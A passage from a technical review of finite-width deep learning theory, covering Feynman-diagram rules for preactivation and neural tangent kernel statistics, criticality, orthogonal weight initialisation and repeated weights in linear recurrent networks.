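summed over a and b. This is the susceptibility for a pair of inputs, and its diagram is a vertex with two solid lines below it. The same piece appears twice in the four-point diagram with different neurons, where the second term of the recursion is a sum of products $\chi\,\chi\,V_\ell$. In general, the only diagram for the 2k-point function that contains the 2k-point function of the layer below has k copies of it.

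If χ leaves every small change in the covariance as it was, products of k copies leave every small change in the 2k-point function as it was. Tuning the covariance therefore tunes all the higher functions. In terms of σ, the requirement is that at the fixed point of the kernel, for every pair of inputs,

$$C_W\big\langle\sigma'(z_1)\,\sigma'(z_2)\big\rangle=1\quad\text{and}\quad\big\langle\sigma''(z_1)\,\sigma(z_2)\big\rangle=0 .$$

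The higher correlation functions still grow with depth $L$, because each layer adds new noise, but they grow like a power of $L$. The ratio $V/K^2$ grows like $L$, and $U/K^3$ grows like $L^2$.

Banta and colleagues show that the usual critical settings meet this requirement for two classes of activation functions:

- Functions made of two straight lines that meet at zero, with slopes $a_-$ and $a_+$. The settings are $C_b=0$ and $C_W=2/(a_-^2+a_+^2)$, which is 2 for ReLU.
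- Smooth functions with $\sigma(0)=0$ and $\sigma'(0)\neq0$, such as tanh, with $C_b=0$ and $C_W=1/\sigma'(0)^2$. The kernel's fixed point is zero.

The argument describes networks near the fixed point. In a wide ReLU network, the preactivations at any two inputs are perfectly correlated at the fixed point, but actual inputs start some way from it. Away from the fixed point, the first of the two expressions above is $1-\varphi/\pi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the signals at the two inputs. Each layer multiplies the correlation between the gradients at those inputs by this factor. Because $\varphi$ shrinks like $3\pi/\ell$ with depth $\ell$, the factor is about $1-3/\ell$, and the product over many layers falls like $\ell^{-3}$. The fall is steep but still a power of the depth, as the argument requires.

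The second class also includes activation functions whose fixed point at zero is unstable, such as GELU, which has $\sigma'(0)=\tfrac12$ and so $C_W=4$. Near zero its kernel obeys $K_{\ell+1}\approx K_\ell+\tfrac6\pi K_\ell^2$, so it moves away from the fixed point, and once it is large it roughly doubles in every layer. GELU has a better critical point at $K\approx3.56$, with $C_W\approx1.98$ and $C_b\approx0.17$. Both conditions hold there too, because preactivations at the fixed point are perfectly correlated, but the kernel converges to this point from one side only.

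Banta and colleagues tested the prediction on ReLU and tanh networks of width 300 with 30 layers and two-dimensional inputs. They averaged over 1,000 networks at a time and repeated each experiment ten times. At the critical settings, the four-point functions they plotted, with one to four distinct inputs, followed power laws in depth. When the weight variance was a quarter of its critical value or four times that value, the correlation functions changed exponentially with depth.

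For a ReLU network without biases, though, a poorly tuned $C_W$ only multiplies every preactivation in a layer by the same constant. This changes the scale of the preactivations, which seriously affects training, but not the shape of their distribution, so $V/K^2$ stays at $5L/n$.

The condition holds only at leading order. The susceptibility has corrections of order $1/n$, which compound over $L$ layers to a factor like $e^{L/n}$, so the argument holds only if the network is much wider than it is deep.

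### Other field theories of the network

*Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory* (Halverson, Maiti and Stoner, 2021) instead uses Feynman diagrams that describe only the output function. It starts from the infinite-width Gaussian process, adds to its action the interactions that the assumed symmetries allow, and fits the strength of each by experiment. According to *The edge of chaos* (Grosvenor and Jefferson, 2022), a single quartic term that shrinks like $1/n$ accurately describes the deviations from infinite width. Because the diagrams leave out the hidden layers, the fit does not show how the quartic term depends on depth or on σ. The layer recursion gives this dependence, since the quartic coupling in the action of Banta and colleagues is the four-point function multiplied by four inverse kernels.

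Grosvenor and Jefferson derive the action from the equation that updates the network's state, rather than by fitting. They do this for both recurrent and ordinary networks, treating the layer number as time. Their diagrams resemble those of the O(N) vector model, a standard physics theory of N fields with rotational symmetry. One infinite family of diagrams gives corrections that do not shrink with width, which they attribute to differences between individual networks, and another gives corrections proportional to depth over width. Both change the correlation length, the depth to which information about the input survives. The critical point does not seem to move, but they advise scepticism about that result, because the sums over diagrams converge only when the weight variance is small enough, and the theory breaks down at the critical point itself. They also assume that the statistics no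 longer change from layer to layer, which excludes the first few layers. The recursion for $V_\ell$, by contrast, starts at the input and is most useful at criticality, where the kernel changes slowly.

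## Feynman rules for the neural tangent kernel

Banta and colleagues' diagrams give the statistics of preactivations, which determine what a random network computes. Training also depends on gradients, and therefore on the tangent kernel. Banta and colleagues named the kernel as the obvious next step, and Guillen and colleagues extended the diagrams to it in a paper at ICML 2026. Their rules give coefficients as well as powers of the width, and they work for general activation functions and any set of inputs.

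### Why the earlier rules do not carry over

Inside a network the kernel has two neuron indices. For neurons i and j of layer ℓ, let

$$\hat\Theta^{(\ell)}_{ij}(x,x')=\sum_\mu\frac{\partial z^{(\ell)}_i(x)}{\partial\theta_\mu}\,\frac{\partial z^{(\ell)}_j(x')}{\partial\theta_\mu},$$

where the sum runs over the rescaled weights up to layer ℓ. The hat marks the value in one draw, and Θ without a hat is the infinite-width value. At infinite width the entries with i ≠ j are zero and the entries with i = j all equal Θ. At finite width both kinds fluctuate.

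In a network without biases, the chain rule gives

$$\hat\Theta^{(\ell+1)}_{ii'}(x,x')=\delta_{ii'}\frac{C_W}{n}\sum_j\sigma(z_j)\sigma(z'_j)+\sum_{j,k}W_{ij}W_{i'k}\,\sigma'(z_j)\,\sigma'(z'_k)\,\hat\Theta^{(\ell)}_{jk}(x,x'),$$

with $z_j$ and $z'_j$ for the preactivations of layer ℓ at x and x′. The first term comes from the weights into layer ℓ+1 and the second from all earlier weights.

The Feynman rules for preactivations use the fact that layer ℓ+1 is exactly Gaussian given layer ℓ. The kernel is not Gaussian given layer ℓ, because it contains products of two weights W. For example, in a linear network with one hidden layer and input x = 1, the kernel is $\frac1n\sum_i(U_i^2+V_i^2)$. Fixing the hidden layer fixes the U's and leaves a sum of squares of the V's, which is a chi-squared variable. The vertices therefore can't be read off a Gaussian density for the kernel. Guillen and colleagues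 instead split every cumulant according to which neuron indices agree, then look for vertices that reproduce each piece.

### The tensors

Let $\Delta\hat\Theta$ be the deviation of the kernel from its ensemble average, and let $\mathbb{E}^c$ denote a connected correlation function. Averaging over the weights W pairs up the neuron indices, so two preactivations and one kernel give

$$\mathbb{E}^c\big[z_{i_1}(x_1)\,z_{i_2}(x_2)\,\Delta\hat\Theta_{i_3i_4}(x_3,x_4)\big]=\delta_{i_1i_2}\delta_{i_3i_4}D(12;34)+\delta_{i_1i_3}\delta_{i_2i_4}F(13;24)+\delta_{i_1i_4}\delta_{i_2i_3}F(14;23).$$

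The expected product of two kernel fluctuations splits in the same way, into one term with a function A and two with a function B. Each function takes four inputs, so its values on a dataset form a four-index array, which is why the literature calls A and B tensors.

| Tensor | Meaning at one input, for two different neurons |
|---|---|
| V | Covariance of their squared preactivations |
| D | Covariance of one neuron's squared preactivation with the other's diagonal kernel entry |
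| F | Average product of both preactivations and the kernel entry that links the two neurons |
| A | Covariance of their diagonal kernel entries |
| B | Variance of the kernel entry that links them |

All five are of order $1/n$. Guillen and colleagues take the factor $1/n$ out of the definitions, but here it stays in, as it did for V. For a single output neuron, the variance of Θ(x,x) is A + 2B, and its covariance with the squared output is D + 2F. These tensors, together with the corrections to the mean covariance and the mean kernel, determine all the statistics of preactivations and kernels at order $1/n$.

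### The rules in words

A diagram again covers one step from layer ℓ to layer ℓ+1.

- **External lines.** A solid line stands for a preactivation in layer ℓ+1. A pair of dotted lines, one for each input, stands for a kernel fluctuation. If there are several kernels, each gets its own colour.
- **Cubic vertices.** Two external lines meet one internal line, which belongs to a neuron j of layer ℓ. Every such vertex contributes a factor of $1/n$ and a sum over j.
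- **White blobs.** A blob is a Gaussian average over one neuron of layer ℓ, with the infinite-width covariance $K_\ell$. All lines that reach it must belong to the same neuron, and two blobs can't be joined directly, because different neurons are independent at infinite width.
- **Quartic vertices.** These are the tensors V, D, F, A and B of layer ℓ. Each of their solid lines places a derivative with respect to a preactivation on the blob it reaches.

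The five tensors need five kinds of cubic vertex. Two solid lines give $C_W$ times the fluctuation of $\sigma\sigma$, as for preactivations alone. One solid and one dotted line give $C_W\,\sigma\,\sigma'$ and pass one kernel line down to layer ℓ. Two dotted lines of the same kernel have two options. One gives the fluctuation of

$$\Omega_j=C_W\big[\sigma(z_j)\sigma(z'_j)+\Theta_\ell\,\sigma'(z_j)\sigma'(z'_j)\big],$$

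which treats the kernel of layer ℓ as fixed. The other gives $C_W\,\sigma'\sigma'$ and passes both kernel lines down, so that fluctuations of the earlier kernel can enter. Two dotted lines of different kernels also give $C_W\,\sigma'\sigma'$ and pass down one line of each kernel. Among the five tensors, only B needs this last vertex.

If two kernel lines of the same colour come from different vertices and reach the same blob, they contribute the infinite-width kernel $\Theta_\ell$ at their two inputs. The value of a diagram is the product of its factors, summed over the neurons and inputs left free.

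### The recursion for F

The external lines of F(13;24) are the preactivations at inputs 1 and 2 and the two ends of a kernel at inputs 3 and 4. Preactivation 1 shares a neuron with kernel end 3, and preactivation 2 shares a neuron with kernel end 4. Only one cubic vertex joins a solid line to a dotted line, so the diagram must use it twice, once with $\sigma_j(1)\sigma'_j(3)$ for a neuron j and once with $\sigma_k(2)\sigma'_k(4)$ for a neuron k.

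If $j = k$, both vertices connect to the same blob, where the two kernel lines meet and contribute $\Theta_\ell(3,4)$. The sum over $n$ neurons and the two factors of $C_W/n$ together give a factor of $C_W^2/n$.

If j ≠ k, there are about $n^2$ choices of j and k, which cancel the two factors of $1/n$. Each vertex has its own blob. The kernel lines now end at the entry $\hat\Theta_{jk}$, which is zero at infinite width, so the diagram is nonzero only if a factor from layer ℓ correlates this entry with the preactivations of j and k. At order $1/n$, the only such factor is the tensor F of layer ℓ. Its two solid lines place one derivative on each blob.

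Any other diagram is of higher order or breaks one of the rules, so

$$\begin{aligned}F_{\ell+1}(13;24)=\;&\frac{C_W^2}{n}\big\langle\sigma_1\sigma'_3\,\sigma_2\sigma'_4\big\rangle\,\Theta_\ell(3,4)\\&+C_W^2\sum_{a,b}\big\langle\partial_a(\sigma_1\sigma'_3)\big\rangle\big\langle\partial_b(\sigma_2\sigma'_4)\big\rangle\,F_\ell(a3;b4)+O(n^{-2}),\end{aligned}$$

where a and b run over the inputs. Averaging the chain rule over W confirms the result. At any width it gives

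$$F_{\ell+1}(13;24)=\frac{C_W^2}{n^2}\sum_{j,k}\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_j(1)\sigma'_j(3)\,\sigma_k(2)\sigma'_k(4)\,\hat\Theta^{(\ell)}_{jk}(3,4)\big],$$

and the two diagrams are the terms with j = k and j ≠ k.

At one input the recursion becomes

$$F_{\ell+1}=\frac{C_W^2}{n}\langle\sigma^2\sigma'^2\rangle\Theta_\ell+\chi_\ell^2F_\ell,$$

with the same susceptibility $\chi_\ell$ as in the recursion for V. For ReLU at $C_W=2$, $\chi_\ell=1$, $\Theta_\ell=\ell K$ and $\langle\sigma^2\sigma'^2\rangle=K/2$, so each layer adds $2\ell K^2/n$. The first-layer kernel is the same for every draw, hence $F_1=0$, and after L hidden layers $F=L(L+1)K^2/n$.

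### All five tensors for ReLU

The recursions for D, A and B have more terms but come from the same rules. For ReLU at one input their solutions at the output are

$$V=\frac{5L\,K^2}{n},\qquad D=\frac{3L(L+1)K^2}{n},\qquad F=\frac{L(L+1)K^2}{n},$$

$$A=\frac{L(L+1)(7L+5)K^2}{3n},\qquad B=\frac{L(L+1)(2L+1)K^2}{3n}.$$

Comparing them with path counting tests the whole system. The mean kernel is (L+1)K, so the relative variance of the kernel is

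$$\frac{A+2B}{(L+1)^2K^2}=\frac{L(11L+7)}{3(L+1)\,n}.$$

This is the first term in the expansion of the ratio $\mathbb{E}[\Theta^2]/\mathbb{E}[\Theta]^2$ obtained by counting pairings. For ten hidden layers of width 100, it gives a relative variance of 0.35, while the exact value is 0.43. The first-order standard deviation is therefore 60 per cent of the mean instead of 66 per cent.

The rules also cover activations for which no path count exists. Divided by the product of K and Θ at the output, F is L/n for ReLU and L/(2n) for a linear network. For tanh at $C_W=1$, the recursion gives about L/(4n) at large depth, because Θ settles near 1/2 and the decrease of K with depth damps the fluctuations of earlier layers.

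### The correction to the mean kernel

Two dotted external lines and the order $1/n$ allow five diagrams. Each contains one quantity from layer ℓ: the correction to the mean covariance, V, D, F or the correction to the mean kernel itself. Guillen and colleagues believe that nobody had derived this recursion before. At one input, let δ be the correction to the mean covariance and ε the correction to the mean kernel, both including their factor of $1/n$. Then

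$$\varepsilon_{\ell+1}=\tfrac12\langle\Omega''\rangle\,\delta_\ell+\tfrac18\langle\Omega''''\rangle\,V_\ell+C_W\big\langle(\sigma'^2)''\big\rangle\Big(\tfrac12D_\ell+F_\ell\Big)+C_W\langle\sigma'^2\rangle\,\varepsilon_\ell .$$

The terms with δ and V appear because the preactivations of layer ℓ do not follow the infinite-width distribution. The terms with D and F appear because a neuron's slope $\sigma'$ is correlated with the kernel it multiplies. All five quantities are zero in the first layer, so the mean kernel of a network with one hidden layer equals its infinite-width value at any width and for any activation function.

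For scale-invariant activations (two straight lines that meet at zero), the correction is zero at every depth. When z is a centred Gaussian, the average of $f''(z)$ is twice the derivative of the average of $f(z)$ with respect to the variance. The average of $\sigma'^2$ does not depend on the variance, and the average of $\sigma^2$ is proportional to it. This removes the V, D and F terms, and δ is already zero for these activations. Path counting had already given the same result for ReLU.

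Guillen and colleagues extend the argument to all orders in $1/n$. Their proof treats the average of Ω as independent of K. It is in fact linear in K, which is enough because the mean covariance has no correction. A short proof of the result reverses the sign of every weight into neuron j. This reverses $z_j$ but leaves $\hat\Theta_{jj}$ unchanged, since the weights enter it in pairs. The average of $\sigma'(z_j)^2\,\hat\Theta_{jj}$ is therefore the mean of the two squared slopes times the average of $\hat\Theta_{jj}$, so the infinite-width recursion holds at finite width. The theorem concerns only the mean, and the kernel of an individual ReLU network still varies by the amount set by A and B.

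The mean kernel does have a correction at two different inputs. For a ReLU network with two hidden layers and two perpendicular inputs of equal length, expanding to second order in the fluctuations of the shared covariance gives a fractional decrease of 0.58/n in the covariance of the two outputs, but only 0.07/n in the mean kernel. The kernel's correction is smaller because its two parts, one from the last layer's weights and one from the earlier weights, have corrections of opposite sign that nearly cancel.

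### Criticality for the kernel

Banta and colleagues showed that tuning the covariance to criticality also controls every connected correlation function of the preactivations. Guillen and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for every cumulant that involves the kernel. In the recursion for F, the factor that passes $F_\ell$ on is a product of two averages of the form

$$C_W\big\langle\partial_a(\sigma_1\sigma'_3)\big\rangle=\delta_{a1}\,C_W\langle\sigma'_1\sigma'_3\rangle+\delta_{a3}\,C_W\langle\sigma_1\sigma''_3\rangle .$$

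At the critical fixed point, $C_W\langle\sigma'_1\sigma'_3\rangle$ equals one and $\langle\sigma_1\sigma''_3\rangle$ equals zero, so a small change in $F_\ell$ passes to the next layer unchanged. The factor for D combines the preactivation susceptibility with one copy of $C_W\langle\sigma'\sigma'\rangle$, and the factors for A and B contain two copies. Each layer still adds noise, so the tensors grow like powers of the depth. In the ReLU solutions above, V grows like $L$, D and F grow like $L^2$, and A and B grow like $L^3$.

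Guillen and colleagues state this result for all orders in $1/n$, but it applies to each order separately, not to the full sum. For ReLU at one input, the exact second moment of the kernel contains the factor $(1+5/n)^L$. Each term of its expansion in $1/n$ is a polynomial in $L$, as the theorem requires, but the full factor grows exponentially with depth at any fixed width. Criticality prevents exponential growth in each term but still allows the growth with $L/n$ that Hanin and Nica found.

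### How far the proofs reach

The proofs verify that the rules give the recursions for V, D, F, A and B, and for the tensors needed for training, at order $1/n$. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* had derived these recursions by algebra. According to the lay summary on the conference's website, Guillen and colleagues' rules reduce several pages of algebra to a few lines of diagrams.

The argument for higher orders is that external lines always meet in pairs at a cubic vertex, and these vertices stay the same at every order. Only the list of tensors grows, to include vertices with six lines, then eight and so on. As a test, Guillen and colleagues drew the diagrams at order $1/n^2$ for the connected correlation of four preactivations and one kernel, and the result agreed with direct perturbation theory. They call the extension to higher orders a theorem, but among the paper's limitations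 they describe it as something they expect to hold but have not fully analysed. The recursions at order $1/n$ are much better supported, by both the algebra and sampled networks.

### Tests on sampled networks

The recursions contain Gaussian averages over up to four preactivations, which have no closed form for most activations. Guillen and colleagues wrote code that simplifies the formulas symbolically, reduces most integrals to fewer dimensions and evaluates the rest numerically. At depths up to five, this takes between a few minutes and an hour per tensor on a laptop.

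They tested the results on GELU networks without biases, at the fourth layer (after three hidden layers) and at widths up to 220. The weight variance was about 1.983, the critical value for GELU, although GELU networks also need biases to be critical. They averaged over a million networks to estimate the mean covariance and over 100,000 to estimate the mean kernel. For both a single input and a pair of different inputs, the first-order prediction was close to the sampled mean from widths of about 20, while the infinite-width value was visibly off at small widths.

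Because the leading term can mask errors in a small correction, they also tested the correction separately. They multiplied the gap between the sampled mean and the infinite-width value by n and found that the result approached the predicted coefficient as n grew. This test becomes less reliable at large widths because the sampling noise is also multiplied by n. The tensors V, A, B, D and F also converged to their predicted values. For the last four, they computed each estimate from 1,000 networks and the error bars from 100 repetitions.

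The stability tests used ReLU networks of width 200 and up to 30 layers. Besides the mean kernel discussed earlier, they measured A, B, D and F, with 600 networks per estimate. All the components plotted followed power laws in depth at $C_W=2$ and grew or shrank exponentially away from it. These runs could hardly have detected the exponential growth with $L/n$, since $(1+5/n)^L$ is only about 2.1 at width 200 and depth 30.

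For the theorem on scale-invariant activations, they sampled 5 million ReLU networks with four layers at each width and computed the relative error of the infinite-width kernel. At one input they found no correction at any width. At two different inputs the error disappeared only as the width grew. Tests with other activations followed the same logic:

| Activation | One input | Two different inputs |
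|---|---|---|
| Linear | No correction | No correction |
| ReLU | No correction | Correction, shrinking with width |
| Leaky ReLU (slope 0.1 below zero) | No correction | Correction, shrinking with width |
| GELU | Correction, shrinking with width | Correction, shrinking with width |

GELU behaves like ReLU for large inputs and is nearly linear for small ones, so Guillen and colleagues scaled the inputs by 0.53 to make its corrections easier to see.

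### What training needs

Huang and Deng call the fixed-kernel theory "analytically elegant but conceptually limited" because it leaves out feature learning. A similar objection might apply to the diagrams, since every average in them is over initial weights. It does apply to preactivation statistics alone, because V describes how random networks differ from one another before training but not how gradient descent changes them.

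The kernel diagrams go further. At order $1/n$, Dyer and Gur-Ari's formula for the kernel's drift needs only $O_3$ and $O_4$ at the start of training, and Guillen and colleagues supply the averages of exactly these objects:

- The first derivative of the kernel (dNTK) is $\sum_{\mu\nu}h_{\mu\nu}\,g_\mu\,g_\nu$. Its average product with a preactivation splits into tensors P and Q.
- The second derivative of the kernel has two parts (ddNTKs). One is a third derivative of f contracted with three gradients, and its average splits into copies of a tensor R. The other is $\sum_{\mu\nu\rho}h_{\mu\rho}\,h_{\nu\rho}\,g_\mu\,g_\nu$, and its average splits into S, T and U.

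Their diagrams use double and triple dotted lines for second and third derivatives. At one input and for one output, $O_3$ is twice the dNTK, and $O_4$ is twice the part with the third derivative plus four times the part with two second derivatives. The earlier results on the kernel's initial change fit this scheme. The average of the dNTK times f is P + 2Q. For ReLU at one input, P is zero and Q is the sum of F over the layers, which gives $\tfrac23L(L+1)(L+2)K^2/n$, the same result as counting pairings.

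A linear network with one hidden layer, trained on x = 1 with target y, shows how initial averages predict the outcome of training. The recursions give Q = S = T = 1/n and P = R = U = 0. The average of $O_3f$ is therefore 4/n and the average of $O_4$ is 8/n. Before training, the output has variance 1 and the kernel has mean 2. Inserting these numbers into the formula for the kernel's total drift gives

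$$-\frac{4/n}{2}+\frac{8/n}{2\cdot2^2}\,(1+y^2)=\frac{y^2-1}{n}.$$

With y = 3 and n = 100, training raises the mean kernel from 2 to about 2.08. We can calculate this increase using only averages at initialisation.

The predictions of trained networks also depend on the kernel's variance. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* calculates the average prediction after training to order $1/n$. The result contains the dNTK and ddNTK tensors, which describe how the hidden layers adapt to the data, and also A and B, because each network fits the training set with its own kernel. Both effects appear at order $1/n$, so a calculation of whether finite width helps or hurts must include both.

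The objection is therefore much weaker for wide networks near the fixed-kernel regime, but it still holds where the kernel changes by order one, as in mean-field scaling or at large learning rates. The evidence is also uneven. Guillen and colleagues trained no networks, and their sampling tests did not include P, Q, R, S, T or U. The results for these six tensors are supported by their agreement with the book's algebra. Dyer and Gur-Ari did test the training formula on handwritten digits, but they used $O_3$ and $O_4$ from individual networks rather than averages from recursions.

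All these results are for fully connected networks. Guillen and colleagues see no conceptual obstacle to other architectures, but each would need modified rules, and convolution or attention would add its own vertices. The first extension, *Criticality and Saturation in Orthogonal Neural Networks* (Guillen and Gerken, 2026), keeps the fully connected architecture and adapts the rules to random orthogonal weight matrices.

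## Orthogonal, reused and non-Gaussian weights

The counts so far assume that each weight matrix has independent entries and that each layer has its own, independently drawn matrix. Wick's theorem also requires the entries to be Gaussian. Dropping these assumptions one at a time shows which are necessary for the dependence on L/n.

### Averages over orthogonal matrices

An orthogonal matrix O satisfies $O^{\top}O=I$, so multiplying a vector by O preserves its length. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) draws O at random by factoring a square matrix of independent Gaussian entries into an orthogonal matrix times a triangular one (the QR decomposition) and keeping the orthogonal factor. The weights are $W=\sqrt{C_W}\,O$. The last weight matrix keeps only as many rows as the network has outputs. Below, we assume that the input has n coordinates, so that the first weight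 matrix is square.

The squares of the entries in a row add up to 1, so the entries cannot be independent. Averages over the uniform distribution on orthogonal matrices, called the Haar measure, replace Wick's theorem. For two entries nothing changes:

$$\mathbb{E}[O_{ij}O_{kl}]=\frac1n\,\delta_{ik}\delta_{jl}.$$

For four entries, choose one of the three pairings for the row indices, p, and one for the column indices, q:

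$$\mathbb{E}[O_{i_1j_1}O_{i_2j_2}O_{i_3j_3}O_{i_4j_4}]=\sum_{p,q}\delta_p(i)\,\delta_q(j)\,w(p,q),\qquad w(p,q)=\frac{1}{(n-1)n(n+2)}\times\begin{cases}n+1 & p=q\\ -1 & p\neq q\end{cases}$$

Here $\delta_p(i)$ is 1 if the indices in each pair of p are equal, and 0 otherwise. The numbers w are values of the Weingarten function. For Gaussian entries of variance 1/n, they would be $1/n^2$ if p = q and zero otherwise. The top-left entry of a uniformly random 2 × 2 orthogonal matrix is cos θ, with θ uniform, and the average of cos⁴θ is 3/8. The formula gives the same value, $3\cdot\tfrac38-6\cdot\tfrac18=\tfrac38$.

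Take a linear network with $C_W=1$. With Gaussian weights, each hidden layer multiplies the fourth moment by 1 + 2/n, because the pairing can change there. With orthogonal weights the row and column pairings of a single matrix can also differ, and such terms are negative. The sum over a layer's neurons still gives $n^2+2n$, but the weights of the next matrix now add up to $w(p,p)+2w(p,q)=1/(n^2+2n)$. The product is exactly 1. Day, Kahn and Roberts (2023), in *Feature Learning and Generalization in Deep Networks with Orthogonal Weights*, show that the same cancellation occurs for every moment, so the preactivations of each layer are uniformly distributed on a sphere whose radius is the length of the input. At every depth,

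$$\mathbb{E}[f^4]=3K^2\,\frac{n}{n+2},\qquad V=-\frac{2K^2}{n+2}.$$

At width 100, the fourth moment is 2 per cent below its Gaussian value with orthogonal weights, and 22 per cent above it with Gaussian weights and ten hidden layers. V is negative for orthogonal weights because the squared activations in a layer have a fixed sum, so when one is larger, the others must add up to less. If the first matrix is Gaussian and the rest are orthogonal, the output is exactly Gaussian at every width and depth.

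The tangent kernel of the linear network also does not fluctuate, because each matrix preserves inner products and the chain rule then gives $\Theta(x,x')=(L+1)K(x,x')$ for every draw. The kernel still changes during training, since gradient descent updates the weights without keeping the matrices orthogonal. With one hidden layer and $K=1$, the average of $O_3f$, which sets the kernel's initial rate of change, is $4/n$, the same as for Gaussian weights.

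### Nonlinear orthogonal networks

With an activation function the recursion for the four-point function at one input becomes, as Day and colleagues derive,

$$V_{\ell+1}=\frac{C_W^2}{n}\Big(\langle\sigma^4\rangle-3\langle\sigma^2\rangle^2\Big)+\chi_\ell^2V_\ell+O(n^{-2}).$$

With Gaussian weights, the 3 becomes a 1. The extra term comes from the two column pairings that differ from the row pairing. Each has about $n^2$ combinations of neurons and a weight of about $-1/n^3$. The infinite-width kernel and the critical values of $C_W$ are unchanged.

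A change of variable makes the effect clearer. Let $M_\ell=V_\ell+2K_\ell^2/n$, which is the variance, over draws, of the layer's mean square preactivation. Then

$$M_{\ell+1}=\frac1n\mathrm{Var}\big(C_W\sigma^2-\chi_\ell z^2\big)+\chi_\ell^2M_\ell .$$

An orthogonal matrix preserves the sum of the z² exactly, so only the part of σ² that is not proportional to z² adds noise. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) uses the same rule to compute how finite width shifts the critical point. The shift is zero for linear orthogonal networks, but the paper leaves a discrepancy in its results for nonlinear ones unexplained.

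| Activation | V/K² at the output, Gaussian weights | V/K² at the output, orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $2L/n$ | $-2/n$ |
| ReLU | $5L/n$ | $(3L-2)/n$ |
| tanh | about $2L/(3n)$ | tends to $-2/n$ |

ReLU keeps its growth with depth. The matrix preserves the length of the signal, but ReLU then discards the part that lies on negative coordinates, and the share it keeps varies with relative variance 3/(n+2). These shares are independent from layer to layer, so the fourth moment has an exact formula:

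$$\mathbb{E}[f^4]=3K^2\,\frac{n}{n+2}\Big(1+\frac{3}{n+2}\Big)^{L}.$$

For ReLU networks of width 100 with orthogonal weights, this is 1.31 times the Gaussian value after 10 hidden layers and about 18 times after 100, compared with 1.63 and 131 for Gaussian weights.

For tanh the growth disappears. In the expansion of $\tanh^2z$ near zero, the $z^2$ term adds no noise, and the $z^4$ term shrinks faster than the signal as the kernel decreases with depth. Solving the recursion gives $V/K^2\approx-2/n+8/(3Ln)$. The mean square of a layer, relative to its average, therefore varies less between draws in deeper networks.

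Day and colleagues checked these predictions on 1,000 sampled networks of width 100 with ten hidden layers. Theory and measurement agreed well at small depth but diverged at larger depth, most of all for ReLU. They attribute the gaps to terms of order $L^2/n^2$. When they made the first matrix Gaussian, V in the tanh networks started at zero and still moved towards $-2K^2/n$.

### Which kernel tensors stop growing

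Guillen and Gerken derived the recursions for the ten other tensors that govern training at order 1/n, and for the correction to the mean kernel. The one for F, at one input, is

$$F_{\ell+1}=\frac{C_W^2}{n}\Big(\langle\sigma^2\sigma'^2\rangle-\langle\sigma^2\rangle\langle\sigma'^2\rangle\Big)\Theta_\ell+\chi_\ell^2F_\ell .$$

The subtracted product is new, and it removes the source of noise for a linear network. For ReLU it halves the source, so F/(KΘ) at the output is L/(2n) instead of L/n. For tanh, solving the recursion at large depth gives a constant, −2/(3n), whereas Gaussian weights give about L/(4n).

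Guillen and Gerken add a label, the orthogonality charge, to the lines of their diagrams. The rules sum over the ways of rearranging the charged lines and weight each rearrangement by a Weingarten function. They prove that the rules hold at every order in 1/n and, as an example, derive the recursion for the connected six-point function at order $1/n^2$.

The evidence that all the tensors saturate is only for tanh. Day and colleagues had measured them on sampled networks and found that, after normalisation, they levelled off at about 20 layers. Guillen and Gerken iterated their recursions at $C_W=1$, and the results agreed closely with 600 sampled networks of width 50 and depth 10. They also solved the recursions as series in inverse depth. Other smooth activations whose kernel decays to zero at criticality should behave the same way, since V depends only on the first terms of σ near zero,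 but the experiments don't cover those activations. Guillen and Gerken also prove that criticality at infinite width prevents any cumulant from growing exponentially. As with Gaussian weights, this holds for each order in 1/n separately, and the exact ReLU formula above still grows exponentially in L/n.

In training runs on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs with full-batch gradient descent, Day and colleagues found no difference between the two initialisations when L/n was small. When depth was comparable to width, orthogonal tanh networks did better and their kernels fluctuated less during training. With ReLU, the choice of initialisation made no qualitative difference. Day and colleagues speculate that orthogonal weights remove noise while keeping feature learning, the useful finite-width effect. The linear example above supports this.

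### One matrix at every step

A recurrent network applies the same matrix at every step. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (Seleznova, 2026) studies the linear case, $h^{(k)}=Wh^{(k-1)}=W^kx$. Linear recurrences are the core of several recent models for long sequences. The entries of $W$ are independent complex Gaussians of variance $1/n$, and $q_k=|h^{(k)}|^2/n$ is the mean square of the state, with $\mathbb{E}[q_0]=1$.

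The squared length contains k factors of W and k of its complex conjugate. For complex Gaussians, only pairings of a weight with a conjugated weight contribute. If each step had its own matrix, each factor could pair only with the conjugate from the same step, leaving one pairing and an average of exactly 1. With a single matrix, a factor from any step can pair with a conjugate from any step, so there are k! pairings, one for each permutation of the steps.

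A permutation that leaves F neuron indices free contributes $n^{F-k-1}$. The identity leaves k+1 free and contributes 1. The largest corrections come from permutations that exchange two blocks of consecutive steps. Each leaves two fewer indices free and contributes $1/n^2$. Four cut points fix the two blocks and can be chosen in $\binom{k+2}{4}$ ways, or about $k^4/24$ for large k. The total is therefore about $1+k^4/(24n^2)$, which differs appreciably from 1 once k is of order $\sqrt n$.

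Seleznova sums all the permutations. The number of free indices equals the number of cycles in a certain commutator of permutations, and known results on random permutations give its distribution. The outcome is exact:

$$\mathbb{E}[q_k]=\frac{n}{(k+1)(k+2)}\left[\prod_{j=1}^{k+1}\Big(1+\frac jn\Big)-\prod_{j=1}^{k+1}\Big(1-\frac jn\Big)\right].$$

At width 100 this gives an average of 1.05 after 10 steps, 1.86 after 20 and 9.15 after 30. If $k=c\sqrt n$ with $c$ fixed, the average tends to $\tfrac{2}{c^2}\sinh(c^2/2)$ as $n$ grows. For $k$ well above $\sqrt n$ but below about $n^{2/3}$, it grows like $\tfrac{n}{k^2}e^{k^2/(2n)}$. Gradients sent backwards through time follow the same law.

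In a feedforward network the mean square stays at 1 at every depth, and finite width affects only the fluctuations, once L is comparable to n. Reusing W changes the mean too, and much earlier, because each application stretches the same directions again, while a fresh matrix in each layer would stretch different ones. A recurrence of width 1,000 reaches the critical scale after about 32 steps, far fewer than the length of the sequences such models process. Infinite-width theory does not distinguish the two architectures. The early change in the mean explains why recurrences initialised with the standard variance explode in practice, though they are stable in that theory, and why designers of these models shrink the initial matrix.

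With real weights, two unconjugated factors can also pair with each other. After two steps the average is $1+2/n^2$ instead of $1+1/n^2$, and Seleznova proves that the real average is never smaller than the complex one. No exact formula is known yet for real weights. In simulations, recurrences with ReLU and leaky ReLU grew even faster than linear ones, while the matching feedforward networks stayed close to 1. The nonlinear case has no theory yet.

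### Non-Gaussian and sparse weights

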